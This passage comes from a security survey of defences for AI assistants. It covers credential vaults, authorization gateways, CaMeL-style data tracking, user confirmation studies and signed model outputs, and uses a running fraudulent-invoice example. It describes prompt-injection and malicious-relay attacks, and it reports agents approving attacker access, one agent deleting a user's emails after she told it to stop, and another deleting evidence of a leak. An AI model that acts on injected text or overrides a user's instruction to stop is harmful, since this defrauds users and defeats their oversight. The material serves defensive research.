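The probes tested whether code in the assistant's environment could find the credential or send it to the wrong place. They did not cover prompt injection, a compromised destination or a service that redirects requests. The researchers did not verify how the vault encrypts its contents or keeps customers apart. They describe the study as small and not a certification.

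They also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score multiplies likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
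| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The vendor's own staff judged these scores, and the probes support only some of them. For example, the drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets depends on people using connectors instead of pasting. The vault cannot remove a key that someone has already typed into a chat, so the researchers recommend that the chat software also detect and block keys.

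An over-privileged connector shows the smallest proportional improvement, from 20 to 15, because hiding a credential does not change what the credential allows. If a malicious invoice causes the assistant to request a payment to the wrong account, the vault still adds the correct key to the request, and the payment goes through without the attacker seeing the key.

### A gateway on a separate machine

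A vault authenticates the assistant's request but doesn't check whether the user wanted it. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, checks who is making the request and whether that person is allowed to make that particular call.

When a user sends a message, their software signs it with a secret key. The signature covers the user's identity, the session, the content, the time and a single-use random number. The gateway rejects the message if the signature is wrong, if the time is off by more than a set limit (five minutes by default), or if it has already received the random number. Otherwise, it records the user as the session's active user.

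When the model proposes a tool call, the assistant's software must send it to the gateway with the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up the user's role, checks the values in the call against fixed rules, and limits how often the tool may run. It records its decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, which makes later changes detectable. Verified messages expire after a while, so an email that arrives overnight could not start a payment without a recent message from the user.

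The gateway can also hold the service credentials. The assistant then refers to a credential by name, and the gateway inserts the real one only after it has allowed the call. This closes a gap Kodathala found, in which agents reached a sensitive action through their built-in tools. Those tools can still run, but they have no credential for the payment service.

In the main evaluation, attacks reached the tools in 0% of scenarios for all 15 models, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The 0% follows almost directly from the set-up, because the attacker's messages came from someone other than the assistant's owner and the rules reserved every dangerous tool for the owner. Kodathala acknowledges this, but argues that the result matters because it was the same for models that had behaved very differently without the gateway.

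A comparison across nine case studies better isolates the value of checking identity. The full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked the values in each call but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner was allowed to do, so a rule that ignored identity would have had to allow both or refuse both. Kodathala built the weaker version to imitate an existing system, Open Agent Passport, so the comparison does not measure that system itself.

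Checking identity is useful when a stranger in a shared channel claims to be the finance director, but not when the real director asks the assistant to pay an invoice that contains the attack. The signature is then genuine, and the injected instruction runs under the director's authority, just as the request does. In Kodathala's banking test, the list of known payees stopped the attacker's payments, and any other system with the same list would have stopped them too.

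### Keys that cannot leave the hardware

The vault and the gateway both move bearer tokens to a safer place, but anyone who obtains a token can still use it. Storing many tokens together also makes that place more attractive to attackers. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored there.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is designed to make a stolen copy of a credential useless. It adapts passkeys, which many people already use to log in to websites. A passkey is a secret key for a single site, often held in secure hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. The browser sends the hardware the identity of the site it is connected to, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature for the real one. A person has to approve each use of a passkey, for example with a fingerprint, so passkeys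 are impractical for an assistant that works alone.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a key for one service, such as the payment service, inside the computer's secure hardware. The user then signs a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services the assistant may use, the actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission ends.

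Each time the assistant connects, the payment service sends a new challenge. The authenticator checks the proposed action against the mandate and signs the challenge together with the action and the name of the service. The software that runs the network connection supplies that name, so the model cannot change it. If the mandate requires approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the user's phone, and the approval covers only that action. The payment service verifies all of this and issues a short-lived access token that works only with the hardware key, so someone who copied the token to another computer could not use it.

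An assistant may delegate part of its task to another assistant, but only with narrower permissions. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed record of who authorised a task and which agents passed it on. The record helps investigators afterwards, but it does not stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, because HDP leaves enforcement to each application.

No full version of the design has been built yet, so the only evaluation compares it with five documented incidents. By Ganesan's own assessment, it would have blocked three and contained two, meaning that the attack would still have begun but could have done less damage. The estimates are plausible where an incident depended on keys stored in ordinary files, because the design would have left no such files to steal. They are less certain where the result depends on a well-written mandate or an attentive user.

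The paper acknowledges three weaknesses in the design. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked the hardware for a signature, so malicious code might pose as the assistant. People may also tire of approval requests and stop reading them. Finally, the authenticator falls back on ordinary tokens when a service does not support the design.

### Data access fixed by the user's identity

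In the designs described so far, the model specifies whose data to fetch, and the system then checks whether to allow the request. *The Stochastic Deputy* takes that choice away from the model. In its hotel service, a conventional tool for fetching bookings takes a hotel number, and the server checks that the user may see that hotel. The redesigned tool has no field for a hotel number, so the model cannot request another hotel's bookings.

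The server takes the list of permitted hotels from the user's signed login token and ignores any other statement about who is calling. Software below the tool then adds a filter for those hotels to every database query. It also filters linked tables, a step developers easily forget. In the database the researchers studied, 15.72% of the rows in one link pointed to another hotel's record, and the linked records they inspected contained guests' names and phone numbers.

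The comparison of the two kinds of tool covered 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user could see three hotels but was working on one. With the conventional tool, the model tried to look at another hotel in 26 of the 41 trials in which it received an ordinary-sounding reason to do so. The server fulfilled all 26 requests, which correctly passed its check because the user was entitled to see those hotels. With the redesigned tool, no agent obtained another hotel's data through the tool itself. The only leaks came from agents that tampered with the record of permissions, which was unprotected in the test version.

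With a rule added to the prompt, the conventional tool also leaked nothing in 33 trials with the same kind of request, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 10%. The redesigned tool's result does not depend on the model, as long as nobody can alter the record of permissions.

To check that condition, the researchers sent the live server seven kinds of missing, forged or altered credentials, and it rejected them all. They did not test whether it accepts a valid one. They also ran queries with one real user's permissions against every table the tools can reach, and no result included a hotel outside those permissions.

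In the experiment, the session named a single hotel, whereas the live token lists every hotel the user may see. Restricting an assistant to the hotel it is working on would require a narrower token for each task. The live system also filters data in application software, so code that connected to the database another way could read everything. A stronger version that filters data in the database worked on a local copy but was not in use on the live system.

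The filter slows the live system down. For a user with three hotels, a typical query took 452 milliseconds, compared with 65 without the additional checks. For a user with 15 or more hotels, it took over ten seconds. The researchers attribute most of the delay to a missing database index, which they could not add during the study.

Some agents in the trials used a permission file that belonged to another trial, so the server recorded their actions under the wrong trial. Many real logs have the same weakness because they record whose credential was used rather than who used it. After a credential is stolen, the log may therefore attribute the thief's actions to the victim.

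### When the agent approves new access

These four designs protect access that the user has already granted. An assistant that operates a web browser can also grant new access by pressing the approval button on a consent page while the user is logged in. If an attacker induces it to do so for the attacker's program, the service issues that program a new token, and the attacker does not need to steal one.

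Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this on a private web server with agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a short note on that page led the agent to a consent screen for an outside program. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup work, and the page supplied an address where the service would send the account's future billing events. The user had mentioned neither the program nor the address.

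Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, they completed it in none of 92 runs. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded when the pages had more obvious labels, such as a mark identifying the note as untrusted. A test on clearly labelled pages can therefore make an instruction look more protective than it is.

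Hossen's proposed defence puts the check in the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, such as access for one named program to one named account, and it rejects everything else. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service rejected it every time. In 73 runs where the task named the action, the service allowed it every time.

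The consistent 100% rate applies only to two models and to direct, clearly visible notes. With a less direct note, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none. The test server never prompted the user to log in again or confirm on another device. Requiring a fingerprint or passkey for each new grant would probably have stopped many of these attacks, since the agent could not supply one.

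The check on the service depends on a correct list, and Hossen's software could produce one from only two fixed forms of request. The service must also know that an agent is using the account and receive the list by a route that web pages cannot influence. Even then, the agent may pass the attack on to the user. In 49 of the 53 runs where the check stopped a consent attack, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access.

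### Stolen access and wrong payments

For the invoice, these designs prevent several kinds of theft but leave a wrong payment possible.

| Design | What it prevents | Wrong payment that can still go through |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | An invoice cannot make the assistant reveal the payment key | The assistant asks the connector to pay the fraudster's account |
| Gateway | A stranger posing as the finance director cannot order a payment | The director's own request leads to a payment that the gateway's rules permit |
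| Hardware key | A thief cannot use a copied token on another computer | The payment falls within the mandate, or the user approves it without noticing the account number |
| Access fixed by identity | The assistant cannot read another customer's invoices | The assistant copies a false account number from an invoice that the user may see |

The payment is harder to protect than the data, and the reason is clearest when access is fixed by the user's identity. A service can work out from the user's login which account the money should leave, so a designer could remove that choice from the payment tool. But the service cannot tell from the login whom the user owes, so that information has to come from elsewhere, in this task from the invoice.

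Ganesan's approval request can show the account number on the user's phone, which gives the user one more chance to catch a false one. This helps only if the user compares the number with one from a source other than the invoice, such as a record of earlier payments to the same supplier.

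## Checks on what the assistant does

By the outcome stage, the model has proposed a tool call and the assistant holds a valid credential for it. Software can still examine the call before it runs, restrict where data goes while it runs, and record or reverse it afterwards. These checks apply to the action itself, so they can work even when nobody has noticed the injection that caused it.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

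A policy engine is software outside the model that intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In the design that Díaz and colleagues describe, the decision depends on the context, possibly the preceding steps, and how risky the action is, including whether it moves money and whether anyone can undo it. Their $500 purchase rule depends only on the amount. Under another of their rules, an assistant that has just processed data from a known suspicious source may not send email outside the organisation unless the user approves.

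Authorization for a call determines whether the assistant may make that call with specific values for a specific user. Developers can easily mistake it for a weaker control, the capability gate, which determines only which tools the assistant can use. If a company gives its assistant a refund tool and checks nothing further, the assistant can refund any amount to any account. Checking the format of the values does not prevent this, because a fraudster's account number has the same format as a supplier's.

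*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* examined the public code of three toolkits for building assistants: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three limit which tools the model can call. By default, none of them checks a call's values against a policy and refuses calls that fail, although developers can add such a check.

The study demonstrated the consequence by sending a scripted call through LangChain's normal route to a simulated payment system. The call replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. A demonstration with LlamaIndex had the same result. These were the only two toolkits the study ran, and a single demonstration of each does not give a failure rate. The finding about Stripe comes from reading its toolkit's code, and Stripe's servers may make further checks.

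The study also offers its own policy engine, ScopeGate, which applies these tests to each call:

1. The policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted values, such as an account number, must be in an approved set.
3. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. A call that changes something must carry a key that prevents it from running twice, if the policy requires one.
5. The engine refuses any call that fails a test or causes an error.

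The third test in an early prototype mistakenly accepted the special value "not a number", because checking whether this value exceeds a limit always returns false. The corrected version stopped all 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that received the reason each earlier call had failed. It wrongly refused none of 10 legitimate calls, which is compatible with a true wrongful-refusal rate of up to 31%.

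These results hold only if the model cannot change the policy. If the assistant adds new suppliers to the approved set after reading their emails, an injected instruction can make it add the fraudster too.

### The invoice under a policy engine

Suppose a user writes, "Pay this morning's invoice from Northfield Printing." The company's policy engine allows the payment tool for this task and applies Google's limits. It asks about amounts between $100 and $500 and blocks anything larger. It also requires the payee's name to match the user's request and refuses to pay the same invoice number twice.

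| Invoice in Northfield's name | Amount | Account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | $95 | Northfield's | Allow |
| Fraudulent | $95 | The fraudster's | Allow |
| Fraudulent | $340 | The fraudster's | Ask the user |
| Fraudulent | $88,000 | The fraudster's | Block |
| Genuine | $2,400 | Northfield's | Block |

The fraudulent $95 payment passes every rule. The user asked to pay Northfield, and the invoice has Northfield's name, a small amount and a new invoice number. Only the account number is false, and no rule compares it with anything.

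The $100 threshold applies to each payment, so a fraudster who sent 20 such invoices in a month could collect $1,900. A monthly cap of $300 on payments without confirmation would limit the loss to three invoices, or $285. Lowering the threshold below $95 would catch the first invoice, but would also send more genuine payments to the user for approval.

A list of approved accounts would stop this fraud, but it would also block the first payment to any genuine new supplier, as Kodathala's banking test showed. It would not stop an approved supplier from billing for work it never did. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules often lack the context needed to tell legitimate actions from harmful ones. For example, an assistant that reads a document and then sends an email may be sending a summary the user requested or leaking the document.

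### Tracking where each value came from

Data-origin tracking records where data came from. With it, the engine could treat the $95 payment differently because the account number came from a stranger's email. The best-known design is CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR1, and the privileged model sees only that name. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

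The DeepMind researchers also found a security flaw in it, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes cannot change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker. A false account number in an invoice works the same way.

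CaMeL addresses this flaw by tracking every value in the plan. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email = find_email("Northfield Printing invoice")
details = quarantined_model("Extract account and amount", email)
pay(account=details.account, amount=details.amount)
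```

The model writes the program before the assistant opens the email, so nothing in the email can add a step. A custom interpreter then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to each value. These labels record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). A value derived from other values inherits their labels, so the account number is still marked as coming from the email after the quarantined model has extracted it.

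Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, the values and their labels. The function returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason. A payment policy could require the account number to come from the user or from the company's supplier records. The number in the email would fail this test, and the software could then ask the user to approve it.

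Untrusted data can still influence which parts of the program run. If the plan pays overdue invoices immediately and schedules the others, an attacker can get an invoice paid immediately by falsely marking it overdue. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose between the plan's existing paths but cannot add a new one.

The labels also cannot show whether an account number is correct, because genuine and fraudulent invoices both arrive by email. An example policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This policy would stop every invoice, genuine or fraudulent. To make the assistant useful for this task, the company has to check the number against another source or let the user make an exception.

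### The cost of CaMeL and its successors

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The reduction may therefore shrink as models improve, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

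The researchers did not enable any security policies, so these losses exclude any legitimate calls that a policy would block. Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for tool output it has never seen, whereas an ordinary assistant can see the output before deciding how to use it. To get reasonable results, they had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

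The researchers also ran 949 injection tests on each model, using a benchmark they had adapted for groups of agents. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, whose rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the tests showed a drawback and no security benefit for that model. But the attacks did not adapt to the defence, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests. For the newest models, the main reason to use CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

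The attacks that still worked all exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. In a separate demonstration, a user asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated all of this text as a trusted request, including an injected instruction from the applicant database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

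The researchers' successor system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark succeeded against it, but it reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any of it runs. CaMeL examines one call at a time, so it cannot easily enforce a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed or escalated". CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of possible steps, and a program called a model checker searches this map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can revise the plan before the assistant changes anything. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. CaMeL still checks rules about actual values, such as a particular account number, when the plan runs.

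Two other projects replace CaMeL's interpreter. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses the programming language Scala to check an agent's code before it runs, which lets agents write more complex programs than CaMeL allows. It also points out that origin labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, for example in a summary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in CaMeL's defences and presents an interpreter with a formal proof of its security properties. It also reports that some kinds of task still required relaxing the defences.

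All of these systems need someone to decide which data flows are acceptable. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that CaMeL builds its policies into the system and does not yet support different permissions for different users. Yet the user may be the only one who knows whether Northfield has really changed banks.

### Asking the user to confirm

Díaz and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as large payments. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to judge whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful enough to need the user's approval, and requests approval in uncertain cases. This reduces the number of approval prompts, but an action that needs approval may run without it if the model misjudges the action.

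However the system selects actions, ordinary software has to enforce the pause. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

A confirmation request is useful only if people can recognise a bad action, and experiments suggest that they often cannot. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them unsafe. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hostile note leads the assistant to copy the individual invoice records into a report and then ask permission to send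 it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look normal, so the request seems harmless unless the user knows what the file contains.

Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
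| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of reorganising it is less certain, because the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

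Real users would also see far fewer attacks. If one request in 1,000 were fraudulent and people behaved as they did with the best prompt, they would refuse about 140 legitimate requests for every fraudulent one they received. But people who rarely see a bad request would probably start approving almost everything, including the fraud. Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

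In Yan's experiment, which had no attacker, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. When a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user, 53.9% of the excessive actions were blocked.

A third group set its own rules in advance and blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 39.6%. They could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted. For instance, most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the study counted as excessive.

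People are even less likely to notice a problem when they are concentrating on a task. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised assistants. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong when they saw a single warning at the start, compared with 20.0% when a reminder accompanied each reply and 25.0% when an alert interrupted them. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rates. Participants with technical expertise were no better at noticing problems.

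In practice, many users turn confirmation off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the confirmation prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

There is still a good case for asking users to confirm actions. Even with the least informative prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests that would otherwise have gone ahead. Confirmation also helps when there is no attack, because catching an ordinary mistake early can save the user from redoing later work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred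 it.

These results support asking the user rarely, and only when they are likely to know something the software does not. Automatic checks can handle many of the other cases. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. In 120 attack runs with each of two small models, it reduced harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the monitor. When the monitor received incomplete records, however, the completion rate for legitimate runs fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest passing uncertain cases to the user with an explanation of what is missing, instead of blocking them all.

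The prompt should also take its facts from the actual call, because a compromised model could describe a payment to a fraudster as a routine payment to Northfield. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes showing the exact effect on a display that the agent does not control, and making the approval valid only for that effect. For the invoice, the most useful prompt would show that the account number differs from the one the company used for Northfield's last payment, which would give the user a specific reason to phone the supplier.

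### Limits on where data may go

While an action runs, other controls restrict where it can send data. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to identify dangerous combinations of sources and sinks. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the assistant, such as an email, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A designer can then place a check between the two without deciding whether the email is deceptive.

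Opening a web address can be a sink. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, including any private data in them.

When OpenAI's Safe Url detects such a leak, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. Small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that similarly detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

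Some of these requests are legitimate. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London, which is information the search requires. ChatGPT uses OpenAI's scans of websites to help decide when to prompt the user for approval. If a site has opted out of scanning, ChatGPT prompts the user about every link to it. This can produce extra prompts for harmless links, which people may approve as carelessly as any others.

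The assistant's displayed answer needs similar limits, because its links and images can also leak private data. Willison recommended in 2023 allowing only those that point to approved sites. A filter on links would not stop an attacker from persuading the user to copy text from the answer and paste it into a malicious site.

Code that the assistant writes also needs limits. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order asks an assistant for a $10,000 refund and tries to make it run code that reveals secret keys. A transaction limit outside the model can block the refund. The code runs in a sandbox that has no network access and stops it after five seconds.

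These controls mainly protect data. The $95 payment reveals nothing private and the payment service is an approved destination, so neither Safe Url nor a network sandbox would stop it.

### Notification, reversal and logs

A notification after an action gives the user a chance to discover a mistake. If the assistant writes the notification, it may repeat the fraudster's version and report a payment of $95 to Northfield Printing. A message from the payment service is safer because it can show the account that received the money. It should also reach the user by a route the assistant cannot alter, since an assistant with access to the mailbox might delete an emailed receipt.

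A notification helps more when someone can still reverse the action. Nassi and colleagues rate an attack's operational harm as minor if the user can easily undo it, for example by rescheduling a deleted meeting, and as severe if undoing it takes significant effort. Leaked information is harder to deal with because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

Payments fall between these cases, because money is usually harder to recover once the recipient can move it. A payment service could hold the first payment to any new account for a day and notify the user immediately. This would give the user time to cancel a fraudulent payment, but first payments to genuine new suppliers would arrive a day late.

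Logs help people work out what happened and find other victims. Díaz and colleagues recommend recording the assistant's inputs, the tools it called, the values it passed to them, the results and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. Such a log contains much of the user's private data, so it needs strong protection. The assistant should not be able to edit it. In one scenario that Li, Dai and colleagues used, a compromised mail assistant leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence.

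In Google's refund demonstration, the assistant digitally signs each change to the database, and a separate audit checks the signatures later. If someone changes a $149 refund to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and the audit raises an alert. A matching signature shows which assistant made the change and that nobody has altered it since, but a $149 refund that a customer obtained by lying would also pass the audit.

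The log of the $95 payment would look just as ordinary, with a genuine request, a permitted tool and an amount below the limit. If the log also recorded that the account number came from an email, an investigator could search for other payments to accounts from the same sender. Without that record, the company might not discover the fraud until the real Northfield asked why nobody had paid its invoice.

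## Attackers the assistant cannot observe

Suppose Northfield Printing sends a genuine invoice, the prompt contains nothing hostile, and the model writes a payment call with the correct account number. A relay between the assistant and its model then replaces that number with a fraudster's. If the relay restores the correct number whenever it sends the conversation back to the model, the model never receives the false one.

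The relay's operator is an unobserved attacker, one whose activity does not appear in anything the assistant reads. The assistant's software receives the altered call, but the call looks like any other and the software has no original to compare it with.

Better judgement by the model cannot help here. If everything the model reads is equally likely with and without the attacker, then any test based on that text satisfies

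P(alarm | attacker present) = P(alarm | attacker absent).

If a model cannot observe an attack, and it raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary sessions, it will also raise one in 1% of attacked sessions. Prompt injection is different because the hostile text is in the prompt, where a better model might detect it.

Other people or systems may still detect an attacker the assistant cannot observe. For example, a payment service can log a thief's requests, and a customer can notice missing money.

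### Relays between the assistant and its model

People use relays to get lower prices, a single account for many models, or access from regions that a provider does not serve. Encryption protects the connection on each side of the relay, but the relay decrypts every message, so it can read and change them. It may also forward traffic to other relays, and the user sees only the first relay's address.

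In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free relays. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox and carried out every tool call that came back. They also planted credentials and watched for their use. Nine relays, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the model's responses. Another 17 findings concerned planted Amazon cloud credentials that someone used after they passed through free relays. One free relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

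The count of 17 is a minimum, because a relay that copied a credential and never used it would have left no trace. Testing can also miss altered responses. A short test would have missed one relay that behaved normally for its first 50 requests and another that attacked only agents running without human approval on certain kinds of project.

Most of these relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study did not cover relays that companies run for their own staff. The share that inserted code, 2.1%, is therefore not an estimate for relays in general.

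An honest operator can also expose its users. Liu, Shou and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays, and other people's traffic soon passed through them. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions, and in 401 of those sessions the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval. Relay software can itself be malicious. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites two releases of LiteLLM, a widely used relay program, that stole credentials and wallets in March 2026.

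In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested 20 relays and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 responses. This does not contradict the earlier result, because if 2.1% of relays inserted code, a random sample of 20 would include no such relays about 65% of the time. They also chose relays with English websites and ordinary payment methods, and sent fixed, harmless requests that might not trigger a selective attack.

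In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools, but none did so in the second round. An assistant's software can refuse any call it did not permit. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers from the official service for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. A relay might have substituted a cheaper model, changed the instructions or reused stored answers, and the test could not distinguish between these causes. If a relay substituted a model, the injection rates a laboratory publishes for the user's chosen model would not apply.

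### Signing what the model produced

In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early way to protect a model's answers with digital signatures. They considered a shopping chatbot whose developer secretly favours one product. The user cannot see what the chatbot sends to the model, and the model's provider cannot see what the user asked.

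The researchers altered the chatbot's standing instructions and obtained biased answers to 97% of queries with GPT-3.5 and 100% with GPT-4, compared with 2% and 0% without interference. Their defence, Shield, signs the user's query and the model's response so that changes to either in transit can be detected. It assumes that the user and the model's provider are honest. The study used models that are now old, but the signatures do not depend on how capable the model is.

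A relay for a modern assistant raises a practical difficulty. Honest relays often rearrange a response, for instance by changing the order of its fields, and a signature over the exact text would then fail. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, propose signing only the parts that trigger actions. Their system, sign-c, has one component beside the model and another beside the assistant, with the relay in between. For each response, the component beside the model signs a short record:

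b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s identifies the session and t the turn. The request is q, and c contains the tool calls, their values and the reason the model stopped. The function κ puts each of these into a standard form, so harmless rearrangement makes no difference. The hash function H turns the result into a short fingerprint that changes if the content does.

The component beside the assistant calculates its own copy of the record from what it received, and lets the action proceed only if the two copies match and the signature is valid. If a relay changes the account number in a payment call, H(κ(c)) changes and the check fails. Including the session and turn in the record prevents the relay from reusing an old signed payment. The assistant's side also has advance information on which providers sign their responses, so a relay gains nothing by removing the signature. The relay can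 still withhold the response, but the user will notice.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to respond. It wrongly rejected none of 694 unaltered responses, which is compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 0.5%. Some of those responses had reordered fields or changed spacing, but the tests included none that a relay had reassembled from a stream or converted between providers' formats, so false rejections could be more common in wider use.

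Luo and colleagues also measured what happens without signatures. In about 60 attempts to fix bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, their relay changed the model's code and defeated a hidden security test 69.0% of the time. The ordinary tests visible to developers still passed in 51.7% of attempts, not far below the rate for unaltered code. On a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the ordinary tests had weakened security, so a developer who relied on those tests would have accepted less secure code.

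Signatures do not cover the model's ordinary prose, so a relay could still change the message to the user about which account received the money. A signature also shows only that the call came from the model. If a fraudulent invoice misleads the model, the resulting payment call will still carry a valid signature.

Signing does not stop the relay from copying a request, because the relay reads it before the provider signs anything. Sign-c can optionally encrypt the message body, leaving readable only what the relay needs for forwarding, such as the model's name. The main obstacle is adoption, as Crosley, Liu, Shou and colleagues found no major provider that signs its tool calls. Users cannot add this protection alone, but they can avoid the relay by connecting directly to the provider.

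### Prompts left on the user's own computer

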